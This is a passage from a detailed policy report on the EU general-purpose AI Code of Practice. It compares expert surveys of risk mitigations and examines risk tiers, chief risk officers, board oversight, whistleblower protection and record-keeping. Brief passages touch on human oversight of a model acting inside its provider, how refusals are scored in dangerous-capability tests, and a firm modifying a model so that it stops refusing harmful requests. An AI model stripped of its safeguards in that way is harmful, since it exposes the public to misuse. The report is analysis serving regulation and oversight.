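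The list contained 27 mitigations, some of them governance measures and others technical, such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs. For each one, respondents rated how far they agreed that it would effectively reduce four risks drawn from the AI Act:

- disruption of critical sectors, including through cyberattacks;
- negative effects on democratic processes;
- CBRN risks and other serious risks to public health and safety;
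- harmful bias and discrimination.

Respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it, so their answers concern what a measure could achieve under good conditions. Several participants called these assumptions significant "ifs", and Uuk and colleagues accept that the survey may have overestimated the practical effect of some measures.

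They name eight priority measures based on the ratings and the experts' preferred combinations. The ranges below show the lowest and highest agreement across the risk areas.

| Measure | Agree that it reduces risk |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and security information sharing | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| External assessment of the company's testing procedure | 63–83% |
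| Third-party audits of models before deployment | 62–87% |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 59–79% |
| Intolerable risk thresholds set by a third party | 51–78% |
| Input and output filtering | 51–84% |

Incident reports, model audits and risk assessments stood out because more than 60% of experts agreed with them in every risk area and more than 40% included them in their preferred combination. In the survey, incident reporting meant disclosing harms, near misses and security threats to suitable recipients such as selected governments. Experts compared it to reporting in aviation and stressed speed, clear procedures and incentives to report, though one warned of information overload.

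Experts commenting on audits valued an independent view but noted that standard methods are lacking and that auditors who are both independent and expert are hard to find. Several said that a company assessing the risks of its own model has a conflict of interest that favours deployment. Most experts rated risk assessments as effective, but many would have objected to one that the company controls from start to finish.

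The differences among the leading measures are small. The highest figure for incident reporting exceeds the highest for audits by four percentage points, or three people out of 76. Figures for audits range from 62% to 87%, compared with 59% to 79% for internal governance structures. Uuk and colleagues conclude that experts thought internal processes were less effective without independent oversight, but these ratings alone show only a modest gap.

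The item on governance structures combined board risk committees, chief risk officers, internal audit teams, ethics boards and rules that require several people to authorise a decision. In a preliminary survey of 15 attendees at an AI safety conference in June 2024, ethics reviews and dual control (two people approving critical decisions) were among the five lowest-rated of 37 measures. One participant wrote that "recent events at OpenAI" had shown how ineffective ethics reviews can be. Participants in the main survey rated both ideas only as part of the combined item, so its 59–79% may reflect strong support for some parts and little for others.

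Uuk and colleagues single out three measures that scored relatively low both on effectiveness and in the preferred combinations: know-your-customer screening, unlearning techniques and the sharing of safety cases. Unlearning techniques try to remove specific dangerous knowledge from a model. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

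Experts expected determined attackers to get round customer screening, which also does little for models that people can run on their own computers. They considered unlearning too immature as of 2024. The result for safety cases is harder to interpret because the paper's list of measures describes them in the same words as transparent governance structures, probably through a copying error. If respondents saw that description, many may have rated something other than safety cases.

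### Differences between risks

In their comments, the experts generally expected most measures to work better against CBRN risks and attacks on infrastructure, where the harm is concrete and a tester can look for it, than against bias or damage to democracy. For example, a filter can search for the genetic sequence of a virus, but it has no similar way to recognise one slightly unfair assessment of a job applicant among thousands. Filtering had the widest range of the eight priority measures, at 33 percentage points.

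Whistleblower protections had the narrowest range, at nine points, possibly because they do not require the provider to specify the danger in advance. An employee can report a hidden security failure as easily as a suppressed discrimination test. Experts thought such protections could be particularly useful against bias and misinformation, but some doubted their value where harm is diffuse or hard for an insider to see.

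Two measures reversed the usual pattern. Several experts thought bug bounties could help find bias and discrimination but would do less for CBRN risks, partly because a public search for weaknesses might teach people how to bypass safeguards. Access for outside researchers also seemed especially useful against bias, because members of minority groups could test a model without paying much. A single ranking would hide these differences, and the order that suits a provider worried about discrimination may not suit one mainly worried about biological weapons.

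### Feasibility and the choice of ten

No more than 9% of experts marked any one of the 27 measures as infeasible, and the figure was 3% or lower for each of the eight priority measures. Customer screening had the highest share, at 9%, followed by unlearning at 8% and safety cases at 7%.

The 91% figure is weaker evidence of feasibility than it looks. "Not feasible" meant that scientific or technical understanding was too immature for robust implementation, so a measure could count as feasible however expensive it was. The figure also appears to include people who answered "I don't know", because it counts everyone who did not choose "not feasible". Only 24 of the 76 respondents commented on feasibility, and some of them questioned measures that look almost uncontroversial in the percentages. For instance, they doubted that anyone could forecast a model's risks well before training it.

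Each expert also chose the ten measures they thought would reduce systemic risk most effectively in combination. Almost two-thirds included third-party model audits, and more than 40% included each of the other seven priority measures. Since each expert chose ten out of 27 measures, the average measure appeared in 37% of the combinations, so a share just over 40% is close to average, while the share for audits is far above it.

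A ban on high-stakes applications ranked higher when experts chose combinations of measures than when they rated each measure individually, while access for outside researchers ranked lower. Researcher access may have dropped because experts who had already chosen audits saw less need for another form of outside testing. But Uuk and colleagues warn that such shifts could simply reflect inconsistent answers to a long and complex questionnaire.

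Even when choosing ten measures, respondents did not have to work within a budget. A chief risk officer, an audit and a whistleblower policy each took up one place, regardless of cost. Uuk and colleagues also caution that respondents who rated a measure as highly effective did not necessarily endorse adopting it, since they might think its costs or side effects too great.

### Who took part and who ran the surveys

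Industry made up 17% of the experts whom Uuk and colleagues invited but only 8% of those who responded. About 6 of the 52 people invited from industry responded, compared with roughly 30 of 103 from non-profits. The survey therefore lacks much of the practical knowledge needed to judge implementation. People more worried about AI risk may also have been more likely to complete it, and the largest group of respondents, 38%, specialised in AI safety.

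Three of the six authors, including Uuk, worked at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger regulation of advanced AI. A fourth, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, later helped draft the Code, and the paper describes the two activities as unrelated. Schuett and colleagues all worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. One of them, Noemi Dreksler, co-wrote both surveys.

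The 2024 survey is only partly an independent check on the 2023 one. Fifteen of its 27 measures cite the earlier paper. At least three named experts answered both surveys. Lennart Heim, who co-authored the first, answered the second, as did Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who later helped manage the Unjournal's evaluations of the first. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small specialist field and does not make the answers wrong, but agreement between the surveys is weaker evidence than it would be if they had involved separate groups of people.

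### How much mitigation might achieve

Neither survey shows how large an effect the experts expected. If 87% agree that audits reduce a risk, they could all expect a reduction of one-tenth, or of nine-tenths. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides rough figures for mitigation as a whole. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can revise their own.

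In late 2025, 272 experts took part in the survey. Those with relevant expertise estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They gave estimates for a scenario in which companies and governments added no new measures against AI risks, and for one in which they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

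| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI models | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

On average, the experts expected pragmatic measures to remove somewhat less than half of the first two risks and more than half of the third. Even with these measures, all 24 risks had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. These figures are averages of personal judgements, and the researchers deliberately kept the description of the second scenario short, so one expert may have imagined strict audits and another only voluntary guidelines. The study did not rate individual governance measures, so it can't show how much of the expected reduction would come from audits, board committees or technical safeguards.

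The experts also rated how responsible each group was for dealing with each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received similarly high ratings. Users and other affected people received at most a moderate rating, although the experts considered them the most vulnerable.

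Saeri and colleagues argue from this that voluntary action by developers is not enough, because a company that slows down to invest in safety bears the cost while society receives most of the benefit. This argument is plausible, but it goes beyond what the ratings show. Developers and regulators can share responsibility in many ways, including one in which companies run their own controls and regulators only inspect the records.

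The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. At least eight of the named respondents to the 2024 survey are among the Delphi study's authors, many of whom sat on its panel.

### How often frameworks recommend each measure

Measures can also be ranked by how often they are recommended. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents, including government guidance, proposed legislation and research papers, and sorted 815 of them into 23 subcategories. Testing and auditing had the most mitigations, with 127, followed by risk management with 125. Board structure and oversight had 35, incident reporting 30, whistleblower protection 10 and staged deployment 8.

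These totals depend heavily on how finely each document divides its advice. Guidance from the US standards agency NIST and the UK government supplied 373 of the 831 mitigations, or 45%. Whistleblower protection makes up just over 1% of the total yet appears in seven of the 13 documents, perhaps because a framework can cover it in one recommendation, while a testing programme has many parts.

The number of documents is therefore a better guide to how widely people recommend a measure, but not to whether the measure works. The count also doesn't independently support the two expert surveys, because both are among the 13 documents, along with the third draft of the Code. Testing and auditing ranks first, but the category includes both internal and external checks, so its rank doesn't show that the frameworks prefer external ones.

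### The rankings side by side

The table compares nine measures. The 2023 column gives each measure's rank among the survey's 50 statements by mean agreement. The 2024 column shows whether a measure was among the three leaders or the eight priorities, and the next column gives the number of documents in the MIT count. The last column shows whether a measure is among the five that, according to CEPIC, all groups in the consultation broadly agreed on.

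| Measure | 2023 survey | 2024 survey | Documents (of 13) | 2024 consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 10th | Top three | 11 | Excluded as an existing legal duty |
| Third-party model audits | 3rd | Top three | 12, with internal testing | Not among the five |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 1st | Top three | Part of risk management | No separate item |
| Risk management framework | 44th | No separate item | 13 | Among the five |
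| Board committee, risk officer, internal audit | 26th, 27th, 36th | Top eight, as a bundle | 8 | Not among the five |
| Whistleblower protection | Not asked | Top eight | 7 | Not among the five |
| Staff and resources for safety | 11th | Outside the top eight | No separate count | Among the five |
| Staged release | 34th | Outside the top eight | 5 | Not among the five |
| Bug bounties | 19th | Outside the top eight | No separate count | Not among the five, listed with complaints |

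Measures outside the five do not necessarily have low support. The wording also varies. In 2023, "staff and resources" meant that a significant fraction of employees should work on safety, while the consultation asked only for internal resources to deal with systemic risk.

With those limits in mind, outside checks rank higher among the specialists, while internal processes dominate the reported consultation results. Part of this difference comes from the AI Office's list, which left out incident reporting and had few external measures. The specialists also don't always favour outside checks, since they ranked pre-deployment risk assessment first in 2023, and that is mostly internal work.

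A measure's label can greatly affect its ranking. A risk management framework was among the consultation's five measures, but the closest equivalent in the 2023 survey, an "enterprise risk management" framework, came 44th, and a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know". Schuett and colleagues suspected that many people did not recognise the term. Specialists who wanted labs to identify, analyse and evaluate risks before deployment are unlikely to have objected to such a framework, since that is its central task.

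The two questionnaires also asked respondents to assume different conditions. The AI Office asked what providers should do given the current state of the art, while Uuk and colleagues told experts to assume competent execution and a competent regulator. That assumption removes some of the main objections to audits, such as the shortage of qualified auditors and accepted methods. It also strengthens the case for internal committees, but probably by less, because a provider can set one up without waiting for an auditing profession to develop. Nobody has tested how much the ratings would change if both groups answered under the same conditions.

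Differences between the respondents could also matter. Companies would have to pay for audits and reveal sensitive information, and industry made up a much larger share of respondents in the consultation than in the 2024 survey. Self-interest cannot fully explain the results, since lab staff supported model audits as strongly as everyone else in 2023. But they did not have to defend a company's position in a negotiation over binding rules, and most industry respondents to the consultation were not providers.

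Specialists may have better reasons to distrust companies' internal processes. In their comments to Uuk and colleagues, they often mentioned conflicts of interest and problems a company might overlook in its own work. But some also have a professional interest in outside scrutiny, because they would carry out the audits or gain access to models for their research. Neither survey separated these motives.

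A fairer comparison would give providers and specialists the same measures, described in the same detail, with a price for each and a fixed budget. If specialists still chose audits and providers still chose internal frameworks, wording could not explain the difference. The AI Office could help sooner by publishing its 2024 consultation ratings by group, which would at least show whether the specialists and academics who responded disagreed with the companies.

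## Internal risk management, independent oversight and whistleblower protection

A risk management framework is a set procedure for identifying an organisation's risks, judging how serious they are, deciding which to accept and reducing the rest. In the 2024 consultation, all groups broadly agreed that providers should have one. Requiring a framework commits a company to very little until someone settles what counts as an acceptable risk and who decides. The Code settles part of this in Commitments 1, 4 and 8 and leaves the rest to the provider.

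### What the Safety and Security Framework contains

Under Commitment 1, a signatory describes its procedure in a Safety and Security Framework. The full text, which Zacherl reproduces, requires a high-level description of how the provider assesses and mitigates systemic risk. The Framework must also state:

- when the provider will run lighter tests between full assessments, for example after a certain amount of training compute or before more users get access;
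- the criteria by which it accepts or rejects a risk, with reasons;
- the safeguards it would need at each level of risk;
- when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached;
- whether outsiders such as governments influence the decision to proceed, and how;
- who is responsible for managing systemic risk;
- how it will update the Framework.

The provider normally defines risk tiers for each systemic risk it identifies, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, the provider may use other criteria, except for the four risks the Code specifies: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

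Suppose a provider sets a tier at the point where people without laboratory training can use the model to complete half the steps of a dangerous biological procedure. In its test they complete 44%, which is below the tier, but the Code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. If earlier tests underestimated users' performance by about ten percentage points, the provider should treat this model as having reached the tier and have the matching safeguards ready.

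Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding the model, restricting it or adding safeguards, and then reassess the risks. Because the rule covers development, it can stop a project well before launch.

The provider still decides where to set the tiers. If it had set the tier at 80% of the steps, the same test would not have triggered it. The provider would have to justify that figure to the AI Office, and the Framework as a whole must be "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice accepted among providers. The AI Office can therefore compare providers' criteria, but this helps only if at least one provider's criteria are strict.

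Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but Martino Lena argues that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. The claim is overstated for acceptance criteria, which signatories must describe and justify. It is more convincing for a choice such as ending a test after two weeks, which a provider could report as a plain description of its method. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them.

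The provider must approve its first Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the condition for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The provider reassesses the Framework every 12 months, or sooner if something, such as a serious incident or a near miss, gives it reason to think that the Framework has become inadequate or that staff are not following it.

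Each reassessment considers whether the procedures will suit the models of the next 12 months and covers every case in which the company departed from its Framework. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had asked for an adequacy review at least every six months. At the current pace, a company could release several models before a yearly review finds that its procedures are outdated. The full risk assessment before each release reduces this problem, but it examines the model rather than the procedures.

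### Responsible scaling policies

AI companies were writing similar documents before the Code existed. Anthropic published the first "responsible scaling policy" in September 2023. OpenAI's version is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. These policies follow the same logic as the Code's tiers. A company commits to specific safeguards if a model reaches a given capability, and to pausing if it can't put them in place.

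*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a report from the University of Oxford, compared company documents with the third draft of the Code. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures in the draft's sixteen safety and security commitments. The report warns that these passages do not indicate legal compliance. They also do not prove that the companies follow their own policies.

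A provider can therefore use its scaling policy as the basis for its Framework, but the Code adds some constraints. A company with a purely voluntary policy can raise a threshold shortly before a launch without explaining why. A signatory can also change its Framework, but it must explain the change in a changelog, send the new version to the AI Office within five business days and keep the Framework state of the art. It must also cover every systemic risk it identifies, including those its scaling policy left out.

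In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). This was the company's own account of its compliance, and the AI Office can reach a different conclusion.

### Who is responsible for what

Commitment 8 covers the people responsible for managing systemic risk. Measure 8.1 divides this work into four responsibilities and describes a way to assign them that counts as fulfilling the measure.

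| Responsibility | Task | Larger provider | Small provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee, or another suitable independent body | Mainly one board member |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers below them | No separate version |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners and check their work, including through risk assessments | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | At least one executive |
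| Assurance | Tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and outside help as appropriate | The board reviews the arrangements periodically |

"Board" here means the people who oversee the executives, which the Code calls the management body in its supervisory function. In a German company, they sit on a separate supervisory board. An American company usually has a single board, on which outside directors do most of the overseeing.

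The Code assigns ownership of a risk to the people whose work creates it. The head of research has to answer for the danger of a new model, and the chief risk officer checks how well they do so. If a safety team owned the risk, the head of research could treat it as someone else's problem.

A provider may organise itself differently, but then it cannot rely on the presumption and has to show that its arrangement allocates the four responsibilities clearly. The presumption covers only Measure 8.1, not conformity with the Act.

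Under Measure 8.2, the provider's management bodies must make sure that everyone with one of these responsibilities has the staff, money, information and computing power to carry it out. Computing power matters because testing a large model means running it many times, and the research teams want the same chips. A risk officer who has to ask the head of research for computing time depends on the person whose work they are checking.

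Under Measure 8.3, the provider should promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's example indicators include leaders who explain the Framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. None of these is compulsory on its own. If employees believe the survey is anonymous, it is probably the most informative indicator because managers can't easily manipulate the results.

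The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which the EU's Publications Office released in October 2026, examines how to interpret Commitment 8 and what providers should prioritise. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it says most needs clarification. Its legal analysis considers the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose, and applies the EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (that a provision should have practical effect). The report combines this analysis with best practice from other safety-critical industries to set implementation priorities for each of the commitment's three measures and provide a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

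These methods can lead to different answers. A risk committee that meets once a year and sees only a one-page summary fits the ordinary meaning of the text, because it is still a committee with responsibility for oversight. But it does not serve the text's purpose, because it could not influence any release. The Code's preamble calls purposive interpretation "particularly important", which gives the AI Office good grounds to reject such a committee.

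A provider without an internal audit team must still assign assurance to someone, though it can choose whom. Measure 8.1 mentions internal audit teams only "if available", but it says that the provider's responsibilities "include" all four, and the Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a required minimum.

### Comparison with banks and airlines

The four responsibilities closely follow the three-lines model, the Institute of Internal Auditors' scheme for dividing up risk management, which banks widely use. The *Second Draft* named the model and asked larger providers to have a chief risk officer, a risk or audit committee, and an internal audit function that reports directly to that committee. The final Code no longer mentions the model but keeps its structure.

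In a bank, the first line is the staff who lend and trade, and who own the risks they take. The second line is a separate risk department that sets limits and monitors whether the first line keeps to them. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of both. The board oversees all three. The Code's terms for these four roles are ownership, support and monitoring, assurance, and oversight, respectively.

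Each airline in the EU must appoint an accountable manager with the authority to finance whatever safety requires. It must also have a function that monitors compliance and reports its findings to that manager, so problems reach someone who can pay to fix them. An AI provider could copy this by giving the executive responsible for each risk a budget for safeguards that doesn't compete with the budget for new features.

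Banks and airlines also work to standards that outside authorities set. Supervisors set a bank's minimum capital, and aviation authorities certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. A bank's risk officer who objects to a deal can often cite a legal limit. A risk officer at an AI provider mostly has to cite risk tiers that the company wrote and can change, and so has less authority.

### Oversight of the company and oversight of the model

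The AI Office's consultation listed "independent oversight functions" and "human oversight mechanisms" as separate measures. Independent oversight concerns the company's decisions, such as whether to release a model. Human oversight usually means that a person can monitor what an AI system does in use and step in.

The Act covers human oversight mainly in its rules on high-risk systems. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that organisations using such systems must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, whereas Article 55 requires the model's provider to assess and mitigate systemic risk. If a bank uses a model to assess loan applications, the loan officer who can overrule it provides human oversight. The risk committee of the company that built the model provides independent oversight but does not review individual applications.

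Human oversight of a model's decisions and oversight of the company that provides it can't replace each other. A loan officer who reviews the model's decisions can't tell that the provider ignored a failed security test, nor can the provider's oversight committee catch one wrongly rejected applicant. The two kinds of oversight overlap when a provider lets its own model write code or run experiments inside the company. An engineer who approves the model's actions is exercising human oversight, but it is up to the people who oversee the company to judge whether one engineer can meaningfully approve several hundred actions an hour.

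### A chief risk officer and a rushed launch

Suppose a provider's chief risk officer reports to the chief executive, who has promised investors a Thursday launch. On Monday, a test suggests the model has reached a dangerous tier. The risk officer asks for two more weeks of testing. The chief executive replies that the safety margin is wide enough and that a competitor is about to launch.

This company could satisfy the part of Measure 8.1 on the risk officer, because its officer is an executive who does not run research or products. The Code doesn't say who the risk officer reports to, who sets their pay or who can dismiss them. This company's officer is independent of the product team but still depends on the person with the most to gain from the launch.

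Other EU laws go further. A bank can't remove its head of risk without the approval of the board in its supervisory function, and the head of risk must have direct access to the board where necessary. Article 41 of the Digital Services Act likewise requires very large online platforms to get their management body's approval before removing the head of compliance. The *Second Draft* of the Code cites this article as an example of established usage of the term "management body", but the drafters adopted the term without the protection against dismissal.

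A board committee adds a second group of decision-makers who have less at stake in a launch. It can help only if it learns of test results in time and can delay the release. The *Second Draft* suggested, as a performance indicator, that the supervisory side of the board should have at least all the information the company documents for the authorities. The final Code refers more generally to access to information for those with responsibilities. It assigns the committee to oversee risk management but gives it no explicit veto over a release.

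The committee's members also need some independence, because directors whom the chief executive can replace are unlikely to block a launch. The Code requires independence of the alternative bodies, such as councils, but does not define the term in that context. For a board committee, it requires only that the committee belong to the supervisory side.

Even a board with full legal powers may find them hard to use. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days of his dismissal. The board said he had not been candid with it and did not cite a particular release, but a dispute over a release could provoke the same reaction.

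Some months after the launch, an internal auditor could compare Monday's test result with the Framework and the record of the decision. If someone had moved the tier from 50% to 60% on Wednesday, the auditor would probably find out and could report it to the board. The audit wouldn't undo the release, but a chief executive who expects one has a reason not to move the tier.

A provider that wanted its risk officer to be independent in practice could let the board committee appoint and dismiss the officer, give the officer a standing right to bring matters to the committee, and require a written explanation whenever an executive overrules the officer. These measures cost little, but the chief executive gives up some control over the launch date, which is presumably why a company might prefer the weaker version.

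### Whistleblower protection

If the chief executive keeps the test result from the committee, the board and the AI Office may learn of it only from an employee. Employees who speak up risk their jobs, so whistleblower protection is meant to make reporting safe. The Code's drafters reduced what they asked of providers on whistleblower protection between December 2024 and July 2025.

The *Second Draft* made whistleblower protection a separate commitment, under which signatories with more than 50 employees would set up confidential channels, acknowledge each report within seven days and respond within three months. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaced this with a promise not to retaliate against workers who give information to the authorities, and to tell workers at least once a year about any AI Office mailbox for such information. The Ada Lovelace Institute,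 a British research organisation, said the protections had been "seemingly stripped back".

In the final Code, whistleblower protection appears only among the examples of a healthy risk culture under Measure 8.3. These include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year, acting on internal reports and not retaliating. The final wording is broader than the third draft's in that it protects "any person" who obtained the information through work for the provider, and names less obvious forms of retaliation, such as bad performance reviews and a hostile work environment. But an example of good culture is weaker than a commitment and gives employees no right they can enforce in court.

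The main legal protection for whistleblowers comes from the EU Whistleblowing Directive of 2019, which Article 87 of the AI Act applies to breaches of the Act. The seven-day and three-month deadlines in the Code's second draft came from this directive, so they remain law even though the Code omits them. The larger loss was the removal of the draft's own additions, including anonymous internal channels and regular training as possible performance indicators.

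Koivula (Future of Life Institute) and Koch (AI Whistleblower Initiative) explain that the directive covers contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. People can report inside the organisation or to the authorities, and in certain situations they can go public. A non-disclosure agreement can't remove these rights.

The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, but an engineer may believe that a company's safety margin is too thin without being able to name a rule it has broken. The engineer could often report this as a suspected breach of Article 55, since the duty to mitigate systemic risk is broad, but relying on that would take some legal confidence. The Code's wording on retaliation fits such a case better because it refers to information about systemic risks, whether or not anyone has broken the law.

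Whistleblower protection is also limited because many employees of the leading providers work in the United States. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* cites Koch's comparison with American regulators, which accept tips from abroad but have little power to protect the people who send them. Similarly, the AI Office can read a report from an engineer in San Francisco but can do little if the engineer's employer dismisses them.

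The AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously, in any EU language, and attach documents. A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) adds that shareholders and members of management bodies may also use it. Everyone else has to use a general complaints form, which is not anonymous, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*.

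Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reported that legal protection against retaliation would apply only from 2 August 2026, eight months after the tool's launch. Koch argued that existing product safety rules might already protect some people, but nobody could count on that. Since August 2026, the directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act.

The Code's chairs and vice-chairs had recommended a dedicated channel of this kind when they published the final text, because they considered current legal protections limited. They also wanted the channel's users to have the same rights as people who report to national authorities, such as deadlines for a response and clear rules on disclosing trade secrets.

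### Does internal oversight reduce risk?

The argument that internal oversight makes dangerous releases less likely depends on five premises:

1. Some dangerous releases result from poor decisions about risks that the company knew of or could have discovered.
2. People who gain from a launch tend to underrate its risks.
3. Someone with less to gain and enough information will notice some of what they miss.
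4. That person can change the decision.
5. Changing the decision prevents harm instead of merely shifting it to another company.

The premise about poor decisions is plausible for providers that test their models extensively, because warning signs will often exist before launch. It is less plausible for a capability that no test reveals, since a committee can't consider a danger nobody has found. People are known to underrate risks they profit from, and this can affect overseers too. For example, a chief risk officer paid largely in company shares also gains from a successful launch.

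Whether overseers notice more than others depends on their resources, so Measure 8.2 matters more than its short text suggests. The Code is weakest on overseers' power to change the decision, as the case of the rushed launch shows. How much a delay helps depends on competition. If a rival releases an equally capable model the next week, a delay does little to stop criminals from getting help with a cyberattack. A delay helps more when the provider is well ahead of its rivals, or when the danger lies in its own operations, such as poor protection against the theft of its model.

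The argument therefore supports internal oversight mainly where it has information and authority. The experts in the 2024 survey also assumed good execution, so their favourable ratings are little evidence for poorly executed oversight.

Companies might create the committees and carry on as before. The Code offers some protection against this by requiring signatories to record every departure from the Framework in their yearly Framework assessment and to keep track of key decisions for the AI Office. But providers write these records themselves, and the drafters removed the performance indicators that might have made compliance easier to measure.

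Some of those indicators were rightly dropped. The *Second Draft* included one requiring that assessments of the Framework "yield a positive result", which would have rewarded companies for choosing lenient assessors. A release that the risk committee delayed, or a warning that led to a new safeguard, would be better evidence. If a committee has never delayed anything, it may be ineffective, or staff may fix problems before they reach it. The committee's minutes would help the AI Office tell which is true.

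Much of the case for these structures comes from other industries, where their record is mixed. Credit Suisse had all three lines in place in 2021 when it lost about $5.5 billion on a single client, the investment firm Archegos. Staff in both the business and the risk department had seen the client exceed its limits and had not acted firmly enough. A company can therefore have all three lines in place and still ignore a warning. One failure doesn't show that the model is useless, because nobody can count the losses it has prevented elsewhere.

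The comparison is also imperfect because AI providers have no historical data on the worst systemic risks. A bank can test its risk estimates against decades of loan defaults, and airlines have records of many millions of flights. Without such data, an AI provider's auditors can check whether staff followed the procedure but often can't tell whether it works.

The simplified versions in Measure 8.1 largely answer small providers' objection that they can't staff four separate roles. They apply to small and medium-sized enterprises, which EU law defines as having fewer than 250 employees, and to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750. Both categories also have limits on turnover or assets. A provider with 40 employees could assign oversight to one outside director and monitoring to one executive, and have its board approve the yearly Framework assessment.

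The simplified text doesn't repeat the rule that the monitoring executive must not run research or products. Read literally, it lets a head of research monitor their own work. A reading based on the Code's purpose would allow this only if nobody else could do the monitoring. Even a company with four executives could usually assign it to the head of finance or legal affairs, with outside technical help.

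Few small companies are likely to face these duties in any case. The chairs drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, although they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the compute threshold within a few years. A company that can pay for enough compute to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations can also afford a risk officer. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would need about 7 million hours to reach it, which costs around $14 million at $2 an hour.

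The cost argument does not hold for companies that modify someone else's model, since they can become providers without paying for the original training. The chairs wrote in the *Third Draft* that such companies' obligations should be limited to their modifications. A small firm that modifies a large model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests would then have to assess only that change, even though the change could be the most dangerous part of the resulting model.

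## Records, model reports and incident reporting

A risk committee can act only on information that someone has recorded and passed on, and the AI Office depends on the same records. People often use "transparency" for four kinds of record with different readers and purposes.

| Record | Who sees it | When | What it lets them check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability records | The provider's staff and auditors, and the AI Office on request | Throughout the model's life and for years afterwards | How the provider built and tested the model, and who decided what |
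| Model Report | The AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market, then at each update | Whether the provider had good reasons to accept the risks |
| Public transparency report | Anyone | Usually at release | Whether the provider's public claims match the model's behaviour |
| Incident log | The provider's staff, with serious incidents going to the authorities | As events happen | What went wrong and how the provider responded |

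A provider can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, it might publish a long model report at launch but be unable to say a year later who approved the launch.

### Traceability of data and decisions

The Code divides traceability records between two chapters. Under the Transparency chapter, providers document the model and its training data, protect the documents against unintended changes and keep old versions for 10 years after the model goes on the market.

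Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter covers the rest. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations, again for at least 10 years. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, and their reasons for relying on a particular method as best practice or state of the art. The AI Office can ask for all of this.

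The rule on decisions is the looser of the two. According to the full text that Zacherl reproduces, a signatory need not collect these records in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks. This saves paperwork, but an account assembled two years later is weaker evidence than minutes taken at the time. The Code sets no separate retention period for decision records, and it is unclear whether the 10-year rule covers them.

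Decisions about how to score a test can matter as much as the data. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's published safety report on its GPT-6 Astra model. When the model refused a task in a test of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 tasks, refuses 25 and fails 45. It scores 55% under OpenAI's rule, 30% if refusals count as failures, and 40% (30 of 75) if the tester leaves refusals out. If a risk tier started at 50%, only OpenAI's rule would trigger that tier's safeguards.

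OpenAI's rule is the cautious one, and the company partly disclosed it. Martino Lena objects that the document does not identify the rule as a judgement about which error is worse. A good decision record would show who chose the rule and whether they did so before or after seeing the results.

### The Model Report

Under Commitment 7, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report for each model it places on the market, although one report can cover several closely related models. The report contains:

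- a description of the model, its versions and its intended behaviour, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that the provider gives it);
- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, with the safety margins;
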